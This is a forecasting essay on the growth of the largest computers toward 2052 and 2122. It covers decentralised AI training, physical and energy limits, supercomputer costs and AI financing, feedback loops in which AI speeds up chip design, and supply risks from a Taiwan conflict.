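Folding@home passed an exaflop in March 2020, two years before Frontier did on the Linpack benchmark. Its volunteers' home computers simulated how proteins move, and interest rose sharply when the project began to study the coronavirus. Gensyn's *GPT@home* reports 2 million devices and 2.4 exaflops for the project, about fifteen times the speed of the leading supercomputer at the time. Gensyn sells decentralised computing, but its speed figure agrees with the peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOPS in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

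Folding@home's peak was slightly higher than LineShine's Linpack score six years later, though the total included a lot of lower-precision arithmetic on graphics cards. The project could use slow home connections because it ran a vast number of separate short simulations and combined the results statistically. The same devices would have been useless for one large weather simulation.

### Training with little communication

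In ordinary training across several sites, each site works on part of a batch, and all exchange results before the next batch begins. Epoch AI estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for up to 500 steps. The sites then share the total change in each copy, average the changes and continue from the result. This cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500. Later versions send rounded numbers, or only the largest changes, and keep training while the data travel.

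Separate copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes the training less effective. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single site to produce an equally good model.

The next table counts only time lost to communication, not any loss in how well the model learns. The first two results come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The third is from Nvidia, with frequent synchronisation over a fast private link.

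| Training run | Parameters | Sites | Loss of time or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14, over the internet | 18% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20, over the internet | 5.5% |
| Nemotron-4 test | 340 billion | 2, about 1,000 km apart | Under 4% |

In the Covenant-72B run, participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed 70 seconds to exchange results. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, another test, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results are evidence that the method works at that scale, but not that it can match the best current models.

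The system was also small. Each participant needed at least eight high-end chips, so a full round could involve as few as 160 chips. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the network behind this run was about 300 times slower than a leading AI data centre. Internet-based training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest ordinary runs, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers and small companies could assemble enough chips to catch up this decade.

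Large companies can use the same methods with far better equipment. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Each site keeps training without waiting for the others, and a central program merges whichever updates have arrived. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, while ordinary training needed 198. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. The published comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, so the gap could be wider for the biggest models.

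### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

With enough fibre, companies may not need low-communication methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across the eastern United States. The plan would put data centres beside 23 gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connect them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the model would need 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To limit the slowdown to 5%, the sites would have to exchange results within about a quarter of a second. Signals would take only 24 milliseconds of that to travel round the network. Most of the rest would be spent sending the data, at 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) a second between neighbouring sites, which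 is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

Even so, the network would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the computers. Distance is hardly a constraint either. A signal could travel round the Earth by fibre in 0.2 seconds, within the quarter-second allowance, though the data would then have to be sent at several times the rate. The batch size is less certain, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller runs. Smaller batches would leave less time for each exchange.

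Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power. Separate sites need separate permits, the long links between them can fail, and a new training method might require more communication than the network can carry. Getting enough power for a large campus may not be so hard, at least for a government. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* concludes that a national project could supply about 7.4 gigawatts to one site. At the two sites it considers, going from the capacity already planned to 7.4 gigawatts would take only about 2% and 6% of the host states' generating capacity.

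Companies have nevertheless begun to link their sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data centre buildings. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and another about 50 miles away, with new high-capacity fibre between them. Microsoft plans a network for training across several regions.

Smaller customers can now rent linked sites too. In October 2026 WhiteFibre began to sell two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centres in different regions (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). Most of these distances are short, so the present trend is towards groups of large campuses rather than many small devices.

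### Which tasks can be spread out

How far apart the parts of a computer can be depends mostly on how long they can work without exchanging data. The table shows the distance at which a one-way signal through fibre takes 5% of that time.

| Task | Time between exchanges | Distance for a 5% delay |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, or many copies of an AI model | Hours, or no exchanges | No practical limit |
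| Low-communication training, as for Covenant-72B | 20 minutes | 12 million km |
| Ordinary training, as in the 10-gigawatt plan | 4.8 seconds | 48,000 km |
| Linpack on a machine like LineShine | 0.2 seconds | 2,000 km |
| A simulation with steps of one millisecond | 0.001 seconds | 10 km |

AI work is moving towards the top of the table. Newer training methods use much of their computing to have a model attempt problems many times, and separate machines can make these attempts. More than 800 computers produced the attempts used to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. They did four times as much work as the computers that updated the model.

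The Linpack figure is a rough estimate. The program works through the equations in blocks of columns. With 500 columns per block, LineShine's 37.6 million equations take about 75,000 steps, or one every 0.2 seconds. Two sites each holding half the columns would exchange about 6 petabytes during the run, at around 3 terabits a second. That is far more than an ordinary internet connection can carry, but 1/2,000 of the capacity of each link in the 10-gigawatt plan.

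Linpack therefore doesn't divide as easily as a search, but a few sites in the same part of a continent could probably run it together. A weather simulation is much harder to divide because its processors must exchange data at every step. If each step took one millisecond to compute and the sites were 1,000 kilometres apart, the processors would spend five-sixths of their time waiting for signals. A group of sites could thus set the official record and still be a poor replacement for a single supercomputer.

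### Modules that join when needed

An experiment by Douillard and colleagues is a small-scale version of the joinable modules that some Metaculus forecasters imagined. They began training a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and added groups whenever extra capacity became available. Temporarily doubling the number of groups cut the training time by 25%, the most the extra chips could have saved. Adding the same groups to ordinary training made it 2% slower. The groups could also contain chips of different generations.

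The Covenant-72B run is further evidence, because at least 70 participants joined or left at different times. Modular computing would also use power wherever it is available. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they cut their use for 22 hours a year.

But these modules must be large enough to hold a complete copy of the model in DiLoCo, so larger models need larger modules. Dividing the model itself among small devices avoids this problem but requires more frequent communication, and the largest example that Epoch AI found had 8 billion parameters. Modules would also have to be close together for tightly coupled work. A simulation with one-millisecond steps can't use a module on another continent, however good the network is.

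The forecasters' prediction is therefore plausible for AI and for searches, with data centres as the modules. It is much less plausible for simulation, where a unified machine will keep its advantage for as long as people want quick answers. Distributed systems are also becoming attractive at around 10^21 or 10^22 FLOPS, about twenty orders of magnitude below the point at which they become attractive in the Pro's base case. This is mainly because of electricity and reliability; physical limits on computation matter little.

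### What would count as the largest computer

If linked sites can act as one machine, which computer is largest depends on what people count as a single computer. One possible test is who controls the sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for distant sites under a single coordinator and "decentralised" for systems with several contributing parties. By this test, Google's linked data centres are one system, but Folding@home is harder to classify because a single project directed computers that belonged to millions of people.

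Machines don't count as one large computer just because they work on the same problem, as those in the Bitcoin network do. The network's equipment is worth about $30 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly as much as a gigawatt AI site. But its specialised chips do no floating-point arithmetic, so it has no meaningful speed in FLOPS.

A more useful definition is that the largest computer for a given task is the largest group of processors that can finish it sooner than any part of the group could alone. The largest computer would then differ for weather simulation, Linpack and AI training. The Metaculus question uses Linpack as the task.

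Counting all linked hardware as one system would raise today's figure by a factor of about 52. In December 2025, according to Epoch AI, the world's AI chips amounted to 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest site had about 300,000. If the record grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, it would take about nine years to rise that much.

The difference could be much larger in 2122. Suppose a tightly coupled machine must fit in a square 10 kilometres across and can give off 1,000 watts per square metre, about what strong sunlight delivers. It could then use 100 gigawatts. A compact machine in space would have a similar limit, because a sphere 10 kilometres across at 48°C radiates about 170 gigawatts. The next table compares such a machine with all the computers that Earth's heat allowance or the Sun's output could support, in 64-bit FLOPS.

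| What counts as one system | Power | At the central limit for present transistors | At the Landauer limit, 10,000 bits per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compact machine | 10^11 watts | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^27 |
| All computers on Earth | 5 × 10^14 watts | 9 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^31 |
| All computers around the Sun | 4 × 10^26 watts | 7 × 10^39 | 10^43 |

These limits apply to machines that erase information, and reversible computing could raise all of them. Better cooling could also raise the limit in the first row, but removing ten times as much heat would raise it only tenfold.

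If computing stays on Earth, the definition of a single computer changes the 2122 ceiling by less than four orders of magnitude. The choice between annual growth factors of 1.3 and 1.74 has a much larger effect. But unless reversible computing succeeds, any computer above about 10^31 FLOPS would have to be a distributed system. Anyone who gives substantial probability to 10^42 FLOPS must therefore also expect the record-keeper to count processors several light-minutes apart as one machine.

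## Money, factories and AI-driven advances in hardware

Physical limits leave room for machines far larger than anyone could pay for today. In economic terms, a machine's speed is

FLOPS = dollars spent × FLOPS per dollar

El Capitan and the two other American exascale machines cost roughly $600 million each, according to Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022) in *Reinventing High Performance Computing*. El Capitan scored 1.809 exaflops on Linpack, or about 3 × 10^9 FLOPS per dollar. At that price a yottascale machine would cost $330 trillion, nearly three years of world output. Building one by 2052 would therefore require much cheaper computing, much larger budgets, or both.

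### How soon spending has to slow

The leading AI machines have grown mainly through larger budgets. Pilz and colleagues found that their performance rose by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost by 1.9, so FLOPS per dollar rose by

2.5 ÷ 1.9 = 1.32

a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70% of the growth came from spending more.

The hardware at xAI's first Colossus site cost about $7 billion in March 2025. The table shows when the cost of a single successor would reach each sum if it doubled every year. World output was about $117 trillion in 2025. The figure for cloud companies comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

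| What one machine would cost as much as | Dollars | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending by large cloud companies in 2026 | 777 billion | 2032 |
| 1% of world output | 1.2 trillion | 2032 |
| 10% of world output | 12 trillion | 2035 |
| All world output | 117 trillion | 2039 |

Allowing for economic growth moves the last date by less than a year. The doubling must end well before then, probably in the early 2030s.

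After that, spending on the largest machine can grow only about as fast as the economy. With economic growth of 3% a year and the same improvement in FLOPS per dollar, the remaining growth is

1.32 × 1.03 = 1.36

a year, close to the Linpack record's average of 1.38 since 2013. Twenty-six years of growth at 1.36 would take the record from LineShine's score to about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOPS in 2052, more than two orders of magnitude short of yottascale.

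### The limit on government budgets

In March 2022, seven months before the Metaculus forecasts, Reed and colleagues argued that government supercomputing had already reached an economic limit. A computer in the world's top ten had once cost a few million dollars. By 2022 a machine near the top cost hundreds of millions, and developing its technology cost at least as much again. The American exascale programme cost about $3.6 billion, split evenly between the three machines and seven years of research and software. Reed and colleagues judged that most government agencies were increasingly unable to afford such sums. Cloud companies had the money, but could earn more by spending it on something else.

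Budgets for the top machines hardly grew between 2002 and 2022. Japan's Earth Simulator, which took the record in 2002, cost about $500 million including its building. Frontier cost a similar amount in 2022 and was about 30,000 times faster. Most of the growth in record speed between the two therefore came from cheaper computation. The comparison overstates the trend a little, because the Earth Simulator used expensive custom processors.

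The price of 64-bit arithmetic is now falling much more slowly. El Capitan joined the list two and a half years after Frontier, at about the same price. Its score is 64% above Frontier's first result and 34% above Frontier's current one, so FLOPS per dollar rose by 12% to 22% a year. The record has grown by 19% a year since 2022, about as fast as it would have on a flat budget.

One reason is that the cost of a single transistor has stopped falling and may be rising, as Reed and colleagues noted. AI chips are a partial exception. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), shows that the cost per unit of computing has dropped steeply for leading AI chips. But some of that drop comes from giving more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic, which does little for a Linpack score.

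The next table combines three rates of improvement with three budgets for a Linpack machine in 2052, starting from El Capitan's FLOPS per dollar in 2026. The smallest budget, $1.3 billion, is today's government budget growing by 3% a year. The middle budget starts with the $200 billion AI machine projected for 2030 and assumes that spending grows with the economy after that. The largest is 1% of world output in 2052.

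| Yearly growth in FLOPS per dollar | $1.3 billion | $400 billion | $2.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 7 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| 1.22 | 7 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 1.32 | 5 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Three of the nine combinations reach yottascale, and all three need a budget hundreds of times larger than any government has spent on a supercomputer. They also need a lot of electricity, and the $400 billion machine in the bottom row would draw about 90 gigawatts even if it reached the central efficiency limit for present transistors.

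### Who is paying for the AI boom

Companies already spend on that scale, though on many sites at once. Epoch AI puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. The 1.4% figure is rough because Epoch AI has to separate AI spending from ordinary purchases of computers, which it does by extending the 2015–2022 trend and attributing everything above it to AI.

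Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year, while their cash flow from operations has grown by only 23%. Because of this gap, Epoch AI projected that the group's spending would exceed its cash flow in 2026. Oracle's spending already had, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. Once spending exceeds cash flow, further growth depends on savings, lenders or new shareholders. This doesn't mean the companies are in trouble, since all five are profitable.

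Financial analysts expect spending by the large cloud companies to level off soon. The consensus charted by Vanguard is $1.1 trillion in 2027 and about the same in each year to 2030. If that is right, the computing capacity sold each year would soon grow only as fast as chips improve, perhaps by a third a year instead of the recent factor of 2.5. *Global data center capex could reach US$31.6 trillion by 2050* (Chuang, 2026) reports a projection by PwC and Oxford Economics that averages about $1.3 trillion a year to 2050. If AI is adopted faster, they project a total of nearly $50 trillion.

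The Bank of England warned on 26 November that this borrowing has become a risk to the financial system. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble in one market to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the big cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. It also thinks the boom may be raising interest rates for other borrowers.

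Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) draws a less pessimistic conclusion about financing from one case. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since committed to lend nearly $50 billion for the programme. Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of that sum. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, and the portion without a guarantee pays 8.5%.

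When a supplier guarantees the loans that fund its own sales, the financing is circular in the Bank's sense. Such guarantees make money available while the payments keep arriving, but they spread the losses if AI revenue is lower than expected. Epoch AI is probably right that money won't be the tightest constraint in the next year or two. But 2052 is far enough away for at least one slump, and a few years of flat spending afterwards would not be surprising.

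These deals also imply a price of about $45 billion for a gigawatt of computing, with about $34.5 billion for the chips and about $10.6 billion for the buildings. That fits the figure of up to $50 billion that The Information reported from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At $45 billion per gigawatt, a yottascale machine that drew 68 gigawatts would cost about $3 trillion, more than two years of the spending that PwC and Oxford Economics expect for all the world's data centres.

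### Electricity, memory and chip factories

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The IEA's earlier estimate, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, was 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025. A thousand terawatt-hours a year is an average of 114 gigawatts, so the 68-gigawatt machine would use 60% of that.

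On the new projection, power for data centres grows by about 16% a year. If performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.34, total capacity can grow by

1.16 × 1.34 = 1.55

a year, almost exactly the central rate in the most detailed Metaculus forecast. AI sites can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the electricity. The IEA counts 93 large ones, with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to Morales (2026) in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

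Much of the delay comes from equipment that takes years to order and connect. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging on a scale that runs to six years. (Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into one unit with very short wires between them.) Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, though these include solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. The IEA thinks better use of existing grids could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects.

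Some developers avoid the queue by burning gas on site. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that this could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, but the rush has created a shortage of turbines, and turbine orders for data centres rose 70% in 2025. Memory is harder to replace. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, as an increasingly binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's main computer memory and most of the high-bandwidth kind.

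At an industry forum in October, research firms added slow construction and immature technology to the list (Liu, 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*). But these shortages matter more for 2030 than for 2052. At a growth factor of 1.53 a year, even a six-year delay would lower the 2052 forecast by only about one order of magnitude.

The rising cost of chip factories could last longer. Reed and colleagues put the cost of a leading-edge factory at nearly $10 billion in 2022. In March 2025 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, raised its planned spending in Arizona to $165 billion for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. That probably works out to more than $20 billion per factory. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost doubles every four years. If that held from 2022 to 2052, one factory would cost $1.8 trillion, about twice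 the chip industry's total sales in 2025. The industry would have to grow enormously, find a cheaper way to make chips or stop shrinking transistors long before then.

### How AI could speed up hardware

This arithmetic assumes that people keep designing chips and building factories at roughly the present pace. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, examines what might happen if AI took over that work. It describes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories that make chips and chipmaking machines. Each improvement yields more or better AI, which then does more of the same work.

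Software would probably improve soonest, because a company can run a new program immediately but has to manufacture a new chip. Better software wouldn't increase a computer's FLOPS, though. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the three loops together could raise "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Epoch AI has measured a similar difference on a smaller scale, finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

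The limits set by energy and heat give a better idea of how much room hardware alone has to grow. If all the computers on Earth ran at the central limit for present transistors and stayed within the planet's heat allowance, their combined performance would be 9.6 orders of magnitude above LineShine's. At the Landauer limit, with 10,000 bits erased per operation, the gap would be 13 orders of magnitude. Using the Sun's whole output would widen it to almost 25.

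#### When the chip loop accelerates

Whether better chips lead to faster and faster progress depends on how quickly chip research gets harder. A common way to write this is

yearly growth rate of A = k × R ÷ A^β

where A is the performance of chips, R is research effort, k is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder as chips improve. If β is zero, the same effort always gives the same percentage gain.

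Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β for chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Transistor density had grown by about 35% a year for decades, but only because research effort had grown by about 6.8% a year. By the time of their study, keeping up the pace took 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s. Those two rates imply

β ≈ 6.8 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.2

If AI did all the research on a fixed budget for chips, doubling A would double the research that the budget buys. R would then be proportional to A, and the growth rate would be proportional to A^0.8, so each doubling of performance would make progress 1.74 times faster. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take 14 months and the third eight months. In this model, performance would become infinite in under five years.

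Something would stop it before then. The useful result is that acceleration requires β to be less than 1, and the estimate of 0.2 is well below that. If extra AI researchers partly duplicate one another's work, the acceleration is slower but still occurs. But the estimate comes from transistor density, whose history may be a poor guide to research on whatever replaces present transistors.

#### Factories that build factories

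Better chips still need factories and power stations. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar considered how fast those could multiply. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, raising physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and automated factories would make more robots and factories. They argue that such an industry could double about once a year with present physical technology. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

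If the industry's building capacity doubled every year, it could go from building a one-gigawatt site to building a 68-gigawatt machine in about six years, using the same chips. If the world's total energy use also doubled every year, it would use up the planet's heat allowance in less than five years.

GATE, an economic model that Ege Erdil and colleagues published for Epoch AI in 2025, includes people's choice of how much to invest, which neither of these studies models. Its planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. Larger training runs let AI do more of the tasks in the economy, which raises output and pays for more chips. The results depend mainly on how much computing it takes to automate everything, how easily one kind of work can replace another, and how fast returns to research diminish.

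With default settings, the optimal investment in AI in the GATE model is far higher than what companies have invested. Investors may be missing an enormous opportunity, or the model may leave out obstacles that they can see. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions lead to explosive growth than for predicting when it will happen.

### What AI has done for chips so far

Engineers already use AI in chip design, but the gains they have measured are small or disputed. In 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a learning system could arrange the blocks of a chip in less than six hours, a job that had taken engineers months. Google says it has used the system, now called AlphaChip, in every later generation of its AI chips. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested it in 2023 and found that older methods often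 did as well or better. Google replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other chips, as Google's researchers had.

Nvidia's engineers used a similar technique to design small arithmetic circuits. In 2022 they reported an adder up to 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a standard design tool. Nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way went into the H100. An adder is a small part of a chip, so the whole processor gained much less.

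In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that rewrites programs and tests the results, removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for an upcoming Google chip. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. That gain was valuable to Google, but it equals only about nine days of progress if FLOPS per dollar grow by a factor of 1.32 a year.

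The evidence for AI-driven advances in power generation is even weaker. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a trained controller to shape the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor. This may help fusion research, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

These examples are also a poor test of the models' loops, which require AI that can do nearly all of the work. In each example, AI helped with a narrow task inside a process that people ran.

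### Why the loops might turn slowly

Chip research keeps getting harder, as sceptics often point out, but the value of β already accounts for this. The difficulty would have to start rising several times faster than it did in the past to prevent acceleration.

A stronger objection is that physical work takes time. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, and engineers then have to test it and often correct its design. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Most advanced chips also depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and it shipped 44 of them in 2024. AI could shorten all these steps, but it can't make them as fast as thinking.

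Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up hardware progress. If half the time between chip generations goes on manufacturing, testing and construction, AI that reduced design time to nothing would only double the speed of progress, raising a growth factor of 1.32 a year to 1.74. For the whole industry to double every year, robots would have to speed up construction as well. Nobody has yet built an industry that does this without people, so Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure is the least certain number in the argument.

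According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant acceleration of its work from AI, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment.

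In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The October statement deserves more weight because it includes measurements. The two may also be compatible, since AI could be doing a growing share of the work that keeps a steady trend going. Both statements concern AI models, and any acceleration would take longer to reach chips and factories.

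Researchers are using more AI. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their spending on coding agents about every month, according to Epoch AI. But this spending measures how much they use the agents and is little evidence of how much sooner they get results. The world can also make only a limited number of chips for this work. Epoch AI points out that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so making chips much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

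### What each case implies for 2052

If AI makes little difference to the pace of hardware progress, a government machine with today's budget, adjusted for economic growth, would reach between 7 × 10^19 and 5 × 10^21 FLOPS on Linpack in 2052. Most of that range is below 3 × 10^21, the lower quartile of the detailed Metaculus forecast. Reaching 10^23 or more would require spending hundreds of billions of dollars on 64-bit arithmetic, which is possible, but no company now has a commercial reason to do it.

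A modest acceleration would make a large difference. If FLOPS per dollar improve by a factor of 1.32 a year until 2036 and 1.74 a year after that, a $1.3 billion machine would reach about 4 × 10^23 FLOPS in 2052, close to the median of the detailed forecast. But at the central estimate of the efficiency limit for present transistors, it would draw about 24 gigawatts, and its electricity would cost about $21 billion a year. AI would therefore have to help find a successor to those transistors as well as design better chips with them.

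An industrial explosion, in which automated factories double their output every year, could begin as late as 2044 and still bring the record to yottascale (10^24 FLOPS) by 2052. This assumes that the record grows by a factor of 1.36 a year until the explosion begins, and that chips keep improving by a factor of 1.32 a year, so that capacity then grows by a factor of 2.64 a year. If the doubling started in the 2030s, all the computers on Earth together might approach 10^28 FLOPS by 2052, though a single compact machine using 100 gigawatts could reach only about 2 × 10^24 with present transistors.

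The Pro who gave yottascale a 75% chance by 2052 was therefore betting mostly on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 90% if such a boom begins in time and 15% if it doesn't. A forecaster would then need to be 80% sure of the boom to reach 75%. That is a lot of confidence in factories that nobody has built, and even then the owners would have to want a fast 64-bit machine and submit its score.

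## How computing capacity could fall

Growth in computing capacity could stop in several ways. In a pause, it stops for some years and then resumes. In a plateau, it stops for good, although factories keep replacing old machines. Governments could also agree to limit computing. In a regression, the worst of these, society survives but can't keep its supercomputers running. The Pro who allowed for a world without supercomputers in 2122 was describing a regression.

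The table illustrates each case with invented dates. In every case except the deliberate limit and the regression, the record starts at LineShine's score and increases by a factor of 1.53 in each year of growth. The figures do not account for limits on heat and energy.

| Case | Assumption | FLOPS in 2052 | FLOPS in 2122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | Steady growth | 1.4 × 10^23 | 10^36 |
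| Pause | No growth from 2030 to 2040 | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^34 |
| Plateau | Growth ends in 2040 | 9 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Deliberate limit | 10^20 16-bit operations a second | 4 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^18 |
| Regression | The last machines fail before 2122 | Uncertain | None |

The pause lowers both forecasts by a factor of 70, which is a serious loss for 2052 but a small one for 2122. The 2122 forecast depends mainly on whether growth ever resumes.

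Progress can plateau without a disaster. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound until 2003, when its owners retired it because it had become unprofitable. Engineers could build another supersonic airliner, but they lack buyers. The Linpack record could stall in the same way, since the companies with the most money for computing have little use for 64-bit arithmetic.

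### Why advanced chips are exposed

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking differ mainly because they count different things. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), puts it at 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, says TSMC alone makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. Van Gerven, in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, gives older estimates of 68% for a broad class of advanced processes and 80% for those that use extreme ultraviolet light.

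Contract chipmaking as a whole is almost as concentrated. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of that market at more than 78%, and Focus Taiwan reports a record 72.5% for TSMC in the second quarter of 2026. The largest AI computers depend even more on Taiwan, which makes virtually all of the leading AI chips, according to Lawfare. LineShine, which holds the official record, depends less on Taiwan because it uses Chinese processors.

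The machines that make the chips come from even fewer places. ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, relies on two German companies, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers. A factory that lost any of these suppliers could keep running its existing machines only until it ran out of spare parts.

Skill is also hard to move. Haver Analytics notes that TSMC keeps its leading-edge research, trial production and process knowledge in Taiwan even as it builds factories abroad. The Stimson Center thinks the United States could develop a comparable cluster of suppliers and skilled workers, but probably only over decades.

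Written instructions may not be enough to replace such people. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, so the same problem could arise many times.

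### What a war or blockade would do to supply

Bloomberg Economics modelled both a year-long Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a year-long war between China and the United States. Its economists assumed that factories that use chips would cut output in line with chip supply, then traced the effects through other industries and added shocks to trade and financial markets.

| Effect in the first year | Blockade | War |
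|---|---|---|
| Production of advanced electronics | Down 60% | Down 75% outside China |
| Production in other industries that use chips | Down 30% | Down 65% outside China |
| World output | Down 5.3% | Down 9.6% |

Other estimates of the economic damage are lower. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reports a later Bloomberg estimate of just over 8% of world output for a war, and Vision of Humanity estimates 2.8% for a blockade.

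For a forecast about 2052, the time needed to recover matters more than the loss in the first year. Bloomberg Economics thinks factories left idle but undamaged by a blockade could take months to resume exports. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates for a worse outcome. In one, other companies need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, the world's production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If the record stopped growing by a factor of 1.53 a year for those periods, it would end up 2 times lower in the first case and almost 600 times lower in the second.

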